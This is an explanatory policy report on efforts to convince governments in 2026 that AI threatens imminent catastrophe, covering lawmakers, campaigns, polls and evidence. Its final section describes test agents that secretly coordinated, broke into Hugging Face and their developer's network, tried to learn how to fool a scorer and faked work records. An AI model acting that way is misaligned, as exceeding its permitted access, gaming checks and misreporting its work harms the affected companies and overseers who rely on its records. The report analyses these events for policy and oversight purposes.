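# Persuading governments that AI threatens imminent catastrophe, and what they could do about it

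## The claim of imminent danger and the officials who would have to accept it

Some researchers, company employees and campaigners warn that the development of artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe within months or a few years. Catastrophe here means mass death, lasting damage to civilisation or human extinction, and catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on that scale. The warnings concern frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. Only a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train these models, so a government that wanted to stop or slow the work would have few companies to deal with. But officials would first have to be persuaded to act, and those who hear the warnings also hear from well-known sceptics.

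The claim is that AI development could cause a catastrophe sooner than a legislature working at its ordinary pace could put a law into force. Someone who accepts that the danger is real but expects it in the 2040s has reason to want legislation and little reason to want emergency powers. Those who call the danger imminent give much nearer dates. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", as Giella reported in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and argues openly for slowing AI down, sees growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. The US Congress elected in November 2026 does not sit until January of that year.

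Officials may also have to act well before the harm occurs, while an order could still prevent it. For example, the developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Once copies are on thousands of private machines, no government can recall them, even if nobody uses the model dangerously for another year.

### Three routes to catastrophe

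The most familiar route to catastrophe is misuse, in which a person or a state uses a model to make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack that would otherwise be beyond their skill. The risk depends on how much expert work the model can supply and how well the developer's safeguards hold, and it doesn't require the model to have aims of its own. An official can accept all this and still deny that a particular event is an example of misuse. In November 2026, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, the former Pentagon official Brett Goldstein warned that such mostly harmless failures could one day turn into a disaster. According to Giella, Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that officials had investigated and found no cyberattack and no coordinated operation by a foreign state.

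Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. Some systems have already acted against their operators' intentions. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents left their test environment and broke into a system of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Giella reports that Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told NBC that AI systems do not yet "autonomously grab computers" and make themselves impossible to switch off. Wiblin worries about a harder case, in which a system far more capable than people is misaligned (it pursues aims its developers did not intend) and can hide this, so nobody sees a reason to stop it. He thinks it more likely than not that, unless development slows, companies will build such systems and this or some other mistake will end in disaster. This is an advocate's judgement, and he offers no calculation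 for it.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with less and less human work. It would not harm anyone directly, but the fear is that it would shorten the time to dangerous misuse or loss of control and leave developers' staff less able to check what they were building. Much of the case for imminence depends on this route, and its weak point is the inference that automating research will make it faster. Experiments need compute, the processing used to train or run a model, usually measured in operations (FLOP). A sceptic can therefore accept that models will soon do most of the programming and still expect a shortage of chips to limit the pace. If that is right, legislatures have more time than Wiblin suggests.

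Campaigners most fear superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work. President Donald Trump's order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), requires the executive branch to say "super intelligence" in place of AI, as The Straits Times reported in *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026). An American official with "super intelligence" in his title may therefore be working on AI of any kind. Members of Congress who want to ban superintelligence use their own definitions. One House bill of September 2026 covers both AI that surpasses people across most fields and AI that could destroy or disempower humanity, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The bill's sponsors add a compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training compute above which a rule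 applies.

### From warning to action

For a warning to change anything, officials have to believe it and rank it above their other business, which for an American politician in late 2026 includes electricity bills and jobs. They also need legal authority to act and the practical means, such as staff who understand the systems and know where the models run.

Officials who accept the claim can respond with measures that vary widely in severity. A shutdown order is a binding government order to stop running or offering a particular AI system. A halt stops the training of more capable models but can still allow inference, the running of already trained models. A slowdown only slows that training. In each case, officials would probably rely on an independent evaluator, a body outside the developer that tests its models or inspects its safety practices. If two states agreed to stop together, they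 would also need verification, a way for each to check that the other is keeping the agreement.

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, shows how an official could be convinced of a danger without gaining the authority to stop it. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide, with the help of classified tests, which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Suppose those tests convince the director that a model due for release next month could disable power grids. The director can designate the model and share the assessment with its developer. The developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model. The order gives the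 director no power to forbid the release, and one clause bars reading the section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing or preclearance. Existing powers remain intact, however, and in June 2026 the government used a separate directive to force Anthropic's models out of use.

Officials' belief in the danger and the priority they give it tend to change with events. Campaigners use the term "warning shot" for an incident short of catastrophe that changes what people believe about the danger. Wiblin credits the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation with most of the support for action in Congress, and guesses that winning over Trump, or a majority large enough to override him, will take another demonstration at least as shocking. Ed Mills, an analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, also thinks a crisis could build enough support to overcome presidential opposition,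 according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report.

### The warnings of 2023

Campaigners made two large public appeals in the spring of 2023. In March, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the non-profit Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories, eventually more than 30,000, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. They also wanted independent audits before training and public tracking of large pools of computing power. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, thought six months far too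 little and argued for an indefinite stop. No pause followed. Companies kept investing in larger systems, and OpenAI announced GPT-5 in August 2025.

On 30 May 2023, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence. Its signatories wanted governments to treat the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement proposed no specific measures, which probably made it easier to sign. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, wrote that his government was looking at the matter "very carefully".

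Five months later, on 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe development of AI. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The timing does not prove that the statement led to the order, but the reversal shows how easily a new president can undo one. People who signed the statement also disagree about the remedy. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman who signed it, proposed in 2026 that developers of the most powerful systems be required to have a way to shut them down if the federal government orders it. Gates, who also signed, says that talk of such kill switches shows "how nontechnical various people are".

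### The officials who matter

A head of government can direct agencies, choose their leaders and open talks with other states. An American president can also veto laws. In October 2026, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Anyone who hopes to change the administration's mind needs to reach these people.

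Legislatures create new powers and pay for the staff to use them. They are slow, but they can do a fair amount without passing a strong law. Wiblin points out that members of Congress can make company employees answer questions under oath, attach AI provisions to budget and defence bills that a president can hardly refuse, and hold up nominees for office. Committees also protect their jurisdiction. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that some incoming Democratic committee leaders lobbied that month against a special House panel on AI.

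Security agencies hold secret information and can brief a head of government in private, which may have more influence than any public letter. But they usually know more about a domestic company than they have the authority to act on. Regulators and technical institutes work more closely with the models. The main technical body in the United States is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The White House asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to an Associated Press report carried by PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). This may get a warning to top officials faster, but it also gives the White House an early say over findings it dislikes.

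States and provinces can pass laws governing companies that do business there, and their attorneys general can sue. Lau and colleagues think American states may move faster than Congress. In November 2026, Democrats gained six governorships, bringing their total to 30, and took full control of six more state governments. But states cannot negotiate a treaty with China, and Trump has tried to stop them from making any AI laws.

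### Where governments stood in December 2026

The Trump administration does not accept the claim of imminent danger. Vance said in November that "we don't see a crisis coming down", though he added that the government had to be prepared for everything. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, told CBS News that safety is up to the developers and that he sees the alarm "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Trump himself speaks of a race with China that the United States must win. His main measure is a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026),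 an unconfirmed news summary, also describes compulsory incident reporting from October, with no stated penalties.

The incoming Congress is friendlier to regulation but cannot easily impose it. Democrats took the Senate from Republicans (PBS News, *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races*, 2026), with a final count of 56 to 44 (KSL, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majority in the House at no less than 259 to 173 on 1 December. A bill needs 60 senators to get past a filibuster, the Senate's device for blocking a vote, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives if every member votes.

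Catastrophe is also only one of Democrats' concerns about AI. Chuck Schumer, their Senate leader, has listed the cost of electricity for consumers near data centres among his priorities. Lori Trahan, a leading Democratic voice on AI in the House, wants independent experts to test leading models. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a ban on superintelligence. He told McQue, in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026), that Trump may yet be persuaded, because "he changes his mind every day".

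California already regulates frontier AI developers under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. The law treats a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, a threshold far below extinction. Wiblin wants California to go much further immediately, as a stopgap until Congress can act.

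The European Union has a broader statute, the AI Act of 2024. It has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and it empowers the European Commission to enforce those duties from August 2026. The United Kingdom has relied more on expertise than on law. Its AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 under another name, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers and has no power to order a model withdrawn.

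China has required security assessments for many public generative AI services since August 2023, largely because it worries about what they tell users. Its leader, Xi Jinping, has at least sounded more receptive than Trump to warnings of catastrophic risk, but this doesn't commit Beijing to limiting its own developers. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts Xi's position with Trump's call in September to leave AI "exactly where it is".

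## How outsiders and insiders have tried to convince officials

Vance and Sacks have publicly rejected the warnings, but many officials never consider them long enough to reach a view. These officials are busy, and a stranger is telling them that the technology their staff use to draft speeches may kill everyone.

### Why officials set the warnings aside

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021), two political scientists at the University of Warwick, interviewed 16 people with policy roles in AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants at the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the others worked for companies or civil society groups. The researchers started with trusted contacts and followed referrals, which got them to some very senior people but didn't give them a random sample. They asked about the dangers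 of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well governments handle them and what gets in the way. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes. The researchers coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into themes.

The interviewees mostly doubted governments' readiness, not the dangers. Several expected governments to act only after a disaster, as the United States did on homeland security after September 2001. They blamed incentives, since an agency that prevents an emergency has no visible results to point to when budgets are set. They also blamed lack of time, and one former government researcher compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

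Vocabulary mattered too. One interviewee thought that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders and preferred "tail end risk mitigation", a phrase closer to what risk officials already use. Another hoped that within three to five years they could tell a four-star general about working on extinction risk without looking like a "doomsday prepper". A third had helped a senior congressional aide change a few words in a directive, which sent a significant sum to research on ethics, although the aide's boss, a member of Congress, neither understood the issue nor cared much about it. Convincing an aide can evidently be enough for a small change in spending, but it would hardly be enough for a shutdown order, because someone senior has to take the blame for that.

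Sixteen people are too few to show how common these views are, and all of them spoke before ChatGPT made AI familiar. Still, Nathan and Hyams usefully compare AI with climate change, where most senior officials have long accepted the science without acting decisively on it. If AI follows the same course, campaigners could convince officials of the danger and still see them do very little about it.

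Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has some sympathy for officials who hear these warnings. In *Import AI 410*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2025) asks readers to imagine a senior policymaker whose morning already includes a land war in Europe, the threat of inflation, worsening US-China relations, and a classified briefing on seventeen groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD tells the policymaker that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone may die. Clark thinks people who hold this view often don't realise how crazy they sound.

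Suppose the policymaker decides to look into it anyway. Overworked staff have to learn a new subject and consult experts who contradict one another. Some dismiss the technology as hype, some think it too valuable to regulate, and some expect it to kill everyone. Every available measure has drawbacks. Export controls anger a large industry and raise tensions abroad. A new institute takes people and money from other causes, and voluntary commitments require negotiating with companies that have more staff and better information. Passing a law uses up political favours and exposes its sponsors to years of attack. If the measures prevent a catastrophe, most people will never have heard of it, and nobody can prove it would have happened. In Clark's story, the young expert then returns and calls all this the bare minimum.

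Clark invented this policymaker, so the story is an argument rather than evidence, but it matches what the Warwick interviewees said about time and incentives. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says officials once had good reason to hesitate. In an essay written before his September 2026 appeal, he recalls that most of them at the time saw AI as another consumer app or cryptocurrency. He concedes that nobody knew what form its effects would take, so good policy would have been hard to design even if officials had wanted it.

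### Briefings for lawmakers

Lawmakers have little time to learn about AI, and a member of the House of Commons typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their days on constituents' problems. ControlAI, a campaign group, therefore tried going to lawmakers' offices and explaining the subject from the beginning. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, describes meetings that she and her colleagues held between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the lawmakers sat in the Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She estimates that 80 to 85 per cent knew AI only slightly, mostly from giving simple tasks to a chatbot.

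García Martínez learned to open by handing the lawmaker the 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* and letting them read the names. If she opened with her own claim that AI could cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and a stranger from a campaign group has little authority to answer. Then she described the signatories' worries in terms the lawmaker could repeat to a constituent. She explained that developers train an AI system on large amounts of data rather than writing it line by line like ordinary software, and that they can learn little about how it works by looking inside. She also told them about experiments in which models had schemed against their developers.

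Some listeners were hard to persuade. One staff member said that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and not very good ones. A parliamentarian was confident that a company's board would stop any project that was unacceptably dangerous.

At the end of the briefings, ControlAI asked each lawmaker to support its campaign publicly by acknowledging the concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. One in three agreed, although people had told the group at the outset that no lawmaker would endorse such strong wording. García Martínez trusts this number more than compliments, because parliamentarians are polite and rarely tell visitors that a meeting was a waste of time.

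She is right about compliments, but the number may overstate how well the briefings persuaded lawmakers. It comes from the group that ran the campaign. Lawmakers who accept an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI are probably more open to the message than those who ignore it, and some of the signatories may have agreed before anyone briefed them. Research gives some reason to suspect this. The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla found that ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods of persuasion known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. Supporting a statement is also much less politically risky than voting for a law that a large industry opposes. The campaign is better evidence for the narrower claim that fewer lawmakers are afraid of the word "extinction" than campaigners had assumed.

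ControlAI has since taken the approach abroad. In Canada, one employee, Samuel Buteau, brought together members of parliament from several parties who signed the group's statement, and a series of parliamentary hearings on superintelligence followed. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026) credits Buteau with triggering the hearings. Hearings count for more than signatures because a committee gives up its own time to hold them and puts witnesses on the record.

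### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon left the AI industry on 8 September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build self-improving systems, according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. He did not ask any lawmaker for a meeting. Three days later, dozens of members of Congress from both parties were promoting proposals to regulate AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026). Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on the subject.

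On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, agreed within hours, and so did Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The Indian news agency ANI, in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026), listed three steps Amodei proposed: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Neither company could deliver the other two steps alone. Employees made their own appeal in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

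These insiders deserve only some of the credit for what Congress did next, because several of the bills were older than their warnings. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) dates two of the main House proposals to July. Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic representative, announced their plan to ban superintelligence on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Two other representatives cited the Hugging Face break-in when they announced a bill on AI agents on 9 September. Coxon and Amodei drew attention to these ideas. Solender's *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, used that attention to press congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. On 14 September Schumer demanded a classified briefing for all senators on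 tests of frontier models, China's access to advanced chips and the threat of AI-enabled cyberattacks.

The timing was poor. When the House returned on 14 September, it had four working days before members left to campaign for the November elections, and no AI bill was close to passing.

Sanders arranged his own private briefing for senators of both parties, to be held on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) lists three speakers for the one-hour session: Geoffrey Hinton; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, an independent researcher who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was due to speak. Senators inclined to dismiss the warnings as corporate publicity would therefore hear them from people with no AI product to sell, but would not be able to question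 the companies' engineers about their systems there.

Hinton told the lawmakers that they had perhaps a year to put safeguards in place. Afterwards he told reporters that AI was already designing better AI, and he called the Hugging Face break-in a "little Chernobyl", according to NDTV Profit. The House still adjourned for the election campaign, and regulation remained stalled in the Senate. A closed session lets senators ask basic questions without embarrassment, but it leaves voters with no record of what their senators asked or whether anyone changed their mind.

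### What moves the public

Lawmakers pay more attention to a danger when their voters do, so García Martínez took polling to her meetings. In a British survey by ControlAI and the polling company YouGov, 79 per cent supported creating an AI regulator and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. These figures may overstate support, because ControlAI is a campaign group and people readily support safety measures when nobody mentions the drawbacks.

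Voters also support many things that do not decide how they vote. Segerie gathered polls from 2024 and 2025 that illustrate this. The share telling YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34 per cent in December 2024 to 47 per cent in June 2025. In another YouGov poll that June, 43 per cent were concerned that AI could cause human extinction. Yet when the polling company Gallup asked people to name the country's most important problem in their own words, only about 1 per cent mentioned AI. These polls predate the Hugging Face break-in and Coxon's resignation.

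Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings about AI would make people act. They surveyed 1,063 Americans online on 20 and 21 October 2025 and weighted the answers by age, gender, region, education and vote in the 2024 presidential election. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Each message appeared about 3.3 times per respondent and roughly 3,500 times in all. A message that people chose as best and worst equally often scored around zero. This method, called maximum difference scaling, forces people to choose, whereas on an ordinary rating scale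 they can call everything important.

Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, and messages about children also did very well. Messages about weapons had a modest effect and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, which may be useful to anyone trying to persuade a Republican administration. Respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk scored lowest overall and came last or second to last in most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

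The results only rank the themes, so they don't show whether a warning about extinction moves nobody or just fewer people than a warning about jobs. Each theme also had only three messages, and one odd message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, lowered the score for mental health. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected this with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most popular theme might therefore put little pressure on a government.

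Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak showing of existential risk to people's tendency to avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and take little interest in dangers unlike anything in their own lives. They acknowledge that they infer this from studies of other subjects and have not tested it on AI.

One team recommends campaigning on harms that people already care about. In its June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on employment and 60 per cent about its effect on relationships. Campaigners could direct public anger about these harms towards safety testing before release, independent audits and liability rules, which would also help against catastrophic risks. The team accepts that the campaign might get no further than measures such as age limits for chatbots. The approach has a worse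 problem for anyone who expects a catastrophe within two years, because building a movement this way takes time and voters who want their jobs protected have not asked for a halt to AI development.

In September 2026, Coxon spoke of everyone dying, and Congress reacted within days. This doesn't necessarily contradict the survey, because members of Congress and the journalists who cover them are not a sample of the public, and they had been hearing about the Hugging Face break-in since July. The wording that gets a lawmaker's attention may not be what gets a voter to sign a petition.

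### Is political will the bottleneck?

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs CeSIA, a French think tank on AI safety, argues that a lack of political will now holds back AI safety more than a lack of research does. He describes political will as a ladder that policymakers climb. They first learn that serious people see a large problem, then come to believe it themselves, then push for action, and finally push for it even when that means giving something up. By mid-2026 he counted 40 members of Congress, about 7 per cent, who had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. The number was doubling roughly every five and a half months. He put about three members on the top rung.

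His main argument is that governments and companies leave known remedies unused. Laboratories that make synthetic DNA could screen orders for dangerous sequences, for example, but he knows of no country that requires them to. SaferAI, a group that rates companies' safety practices, gave its highest score, 35 per cent, to Anthropic, but a company that copied the best practice found anywhere in the industry would score 59 per cent. The field of AI governance in the United States employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Industry doesn't neglect advocacy. Of the 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society.

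Segerie tells his readers to discount the argument because his own organisation does advocacy. One of his counts made awareness look lower than it was, though it was still low. He searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations consultation on AI for particular words and found "takeover" in only one and "superintelligence" in 15. A reader then used a language model to sort the submissions by meaning and found that 108, or 7 per cent, raised loss of control or something close to it. Segerie agreed that his search for "takeover" had been too narrow, but on rereading he found that only about nine submissions discussed extinction or the disempowerment of humanity outright.

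The SaferAI scores also support the other side of the argument. Companies could do much better with what they already know, but every good practice in the industry put together would earn only 59 per cent. Another reader questioned whether today's methods would be enough for much more capable systems. Segerie replied that independent tests and incident reports would at least reveal when the methods stopped working. That is a good answer if the methods fail gradually and visibly, but a poor one for a system that can hide its aims from the people testing it.

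Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher whose estimates Segerie relies on, has tried to estimate how much political will could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at about 45 per cent if developers make roughly today's level of effort. With a strong international agreement and a slowdown, he first put it at 7 per cent and later at 19. These are one person's judgements, but he now thinks a great deal of danger would remain even if governments did nearly everything campaigners ask.

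Advocates depend on researchers. Segerie shows policymakers the same experiment on misaligned models in all his presentations, and García Martínez cited similar work in hers. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who takes superintelligence fairly seriously, objects that many officials in international forums have heard about very powerful AI and choose to dismiss it, partly because they regard the idea as an American imperial project. Segerie thinks advocates with no ties to American companies could overcome this distrust. Ball also fears that governments in a hurry will lock in bad rules.

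He seems to be right about the bottleneck for some officials but not others. Segerie estimates that most of the few hundred people who matter most have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk, and they need one. An official who has had that conversation and remains unconvinced needs better evidence, which another meeting with the same think tank is unlikely to provide.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

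When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. Some of the British lawmakers whom García Martínez met thought technology executives were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. In 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had drawn attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks, officials in ministers' offices asked Segerie whether it was just hype. He would concede that Anthropic is good at marketing and that people had somewhat inflated the model's abilities, but insist that the underlying trend was real. Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 gives critics another reason for suspicion, because shareholders gain when investors believe a company's technology is extraordinary.

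Critics also suspect that the companies want rules their smaller rivals cannot afford, since a firm with billions in revenue can pay for auditors and lawyers whose fees would bankrupt a start-up. NEPM's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) reported that leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI have supported letting independent watchdogs assess how companies develop AI. Clark, who helped found one of the companies that cooperate with lawmakers, writes that such companies try to bend the rules to their own advantage. Lawmakers can address this problem without deciding whether the companies are sincere. The Frontier Act, one of the House bills from July, would base its audits and assessments on a developer's revenue and resources, so small companies need not bear the same burden as large ones.

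The usual reply to the charge of hype is that many of the people giving warnings gain nothing from them. Yoshua Bengio is an academic, and Hinton left Google in 2023 and has spoken about the risks since. García Martínez told lawmakers that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. NDTV reported in September 2026 that Coxon left Anthropic before his shares vested. These sacrifices are good evidence that the individuals are sincere, but they don't show that the warnings are right or clear the companies of the charge, since a company can both believe a warning and profit from it.

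Trump unintentionally supplied another reply. On 14 September he asked on social media when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He meant to ridicule the executives, but if strong regulation would bankrupt them, they are unlikely to be asking for it to make money. A company's motives are a reason to distrust its unsupported claims, but they matter much less when an independent evaluator can check the evidence.

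### Officials who said no

Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Mike Johnson, then the Republican Speaker of the House, agreed that AI was serious and had to be safe, but rejected a moratorium because he said it would end the United States' lead over China. He also said that an emergency session of Congress would lose the race. He added that companies that wanted to slow down were free to do so without the government's help.

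These positions call for different answers. Trump denies the danger, so better evidence of it could in principle change his mind. Johnson objects to the remedy, so a frightening test result would not answer his objection unless he also had reason to believe that China would not pull ahead. His advice to the companies also has a weakness, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. Presumably that is why Amodei asked for coordination across the industry. Johnson also wanted Congress to meet the leading AI executives, which would give the most access to the people whose motives sceptics distrust.

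Neither party was united. Sanders and Steve Bannon, an adviser to Trump, both called for restrictions on AI, speaking separately at an event in Washington on 15 September. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted Congress to act immediately, but many in his party seemed content to wait. NEPM's explanation was that they expected their party to control at least one chamber from January.

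## What evidence could convince a sceptical official

By December 2026 campaigners had plenty of evidence to show an official who denies the danger, including a real attack by AI agents, government tests, years of measurements and figures from inside Anthropic. But a well-briefed sceptic has a reply to each.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-documented incident happened in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve hidden text, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone, without the internet. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation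 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve by the permitted method. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flags anyway, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in Hugging Face's private data. Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents attacked mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, and less to steal answers. But according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's version of the scorer never checked how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack did nothing for their scores.

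The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and took some private data and credentials for other systems. From 13 to 19 July they also worked their way into OpenAI's own network and gained full control of a research cluster. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July and began stopping the test runs. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that they had gone beyond their task. One paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation, then carried on when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

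At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed interest in altering the records of their own work, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained faked entries. The fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, adds that the agents were trying to deceive the scorer and seldom seemed to want to deceive people. A campaigner who tells an official that the agents were hiding from their human overseers would therefore go beyond the evidence.

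A sceptic could fairly point to the investigation's limits. The three researchers, who took no payment from OpenAI, spent six days there. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could redact anything not already public. The researchers did not investigate whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or whether OpenAI's repairs would work. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many far too long to read by hand, so they relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity under investigation, and they concede that it could have misled them.

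### Loss of control or a badly run test?

The agents plainly acted against OpenAI's intentions, but the incident counts as loss of control only if OpenAI was also unable to stop them reliably. The evidence for that is less clear. The company describes no resistance when it began shutting down the runs on 19 July, and it had not tried to stop the attack earlier because it did not know about it. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not realise what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this kind of missed signal as the main lesson of the company's technical report.

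There is a good case for calling it a badly run test. OpenAI had left off safeguards that it uses in its public products. The test included 198 ExploitGym tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI was also not running its software that scans models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It thinks the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. In later experiments, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) likewise treats the break-in largely as a failure of monitoring and governance. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own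 account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

ExploitGym gave the agents impossible tasks and plenty of time, but that does not fully explain their behaviour, because they had already learned some of it elsewhere. OpenAI found that agents had been leaving one another messages during training since 12 May, in settings where it had not enabled communication. Unauthorised communication and elaborate cheating both became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model in the attack. OpenAI itself calls the incident a "warning shot" and says that models at today's level could cause loss-of-control incidents.

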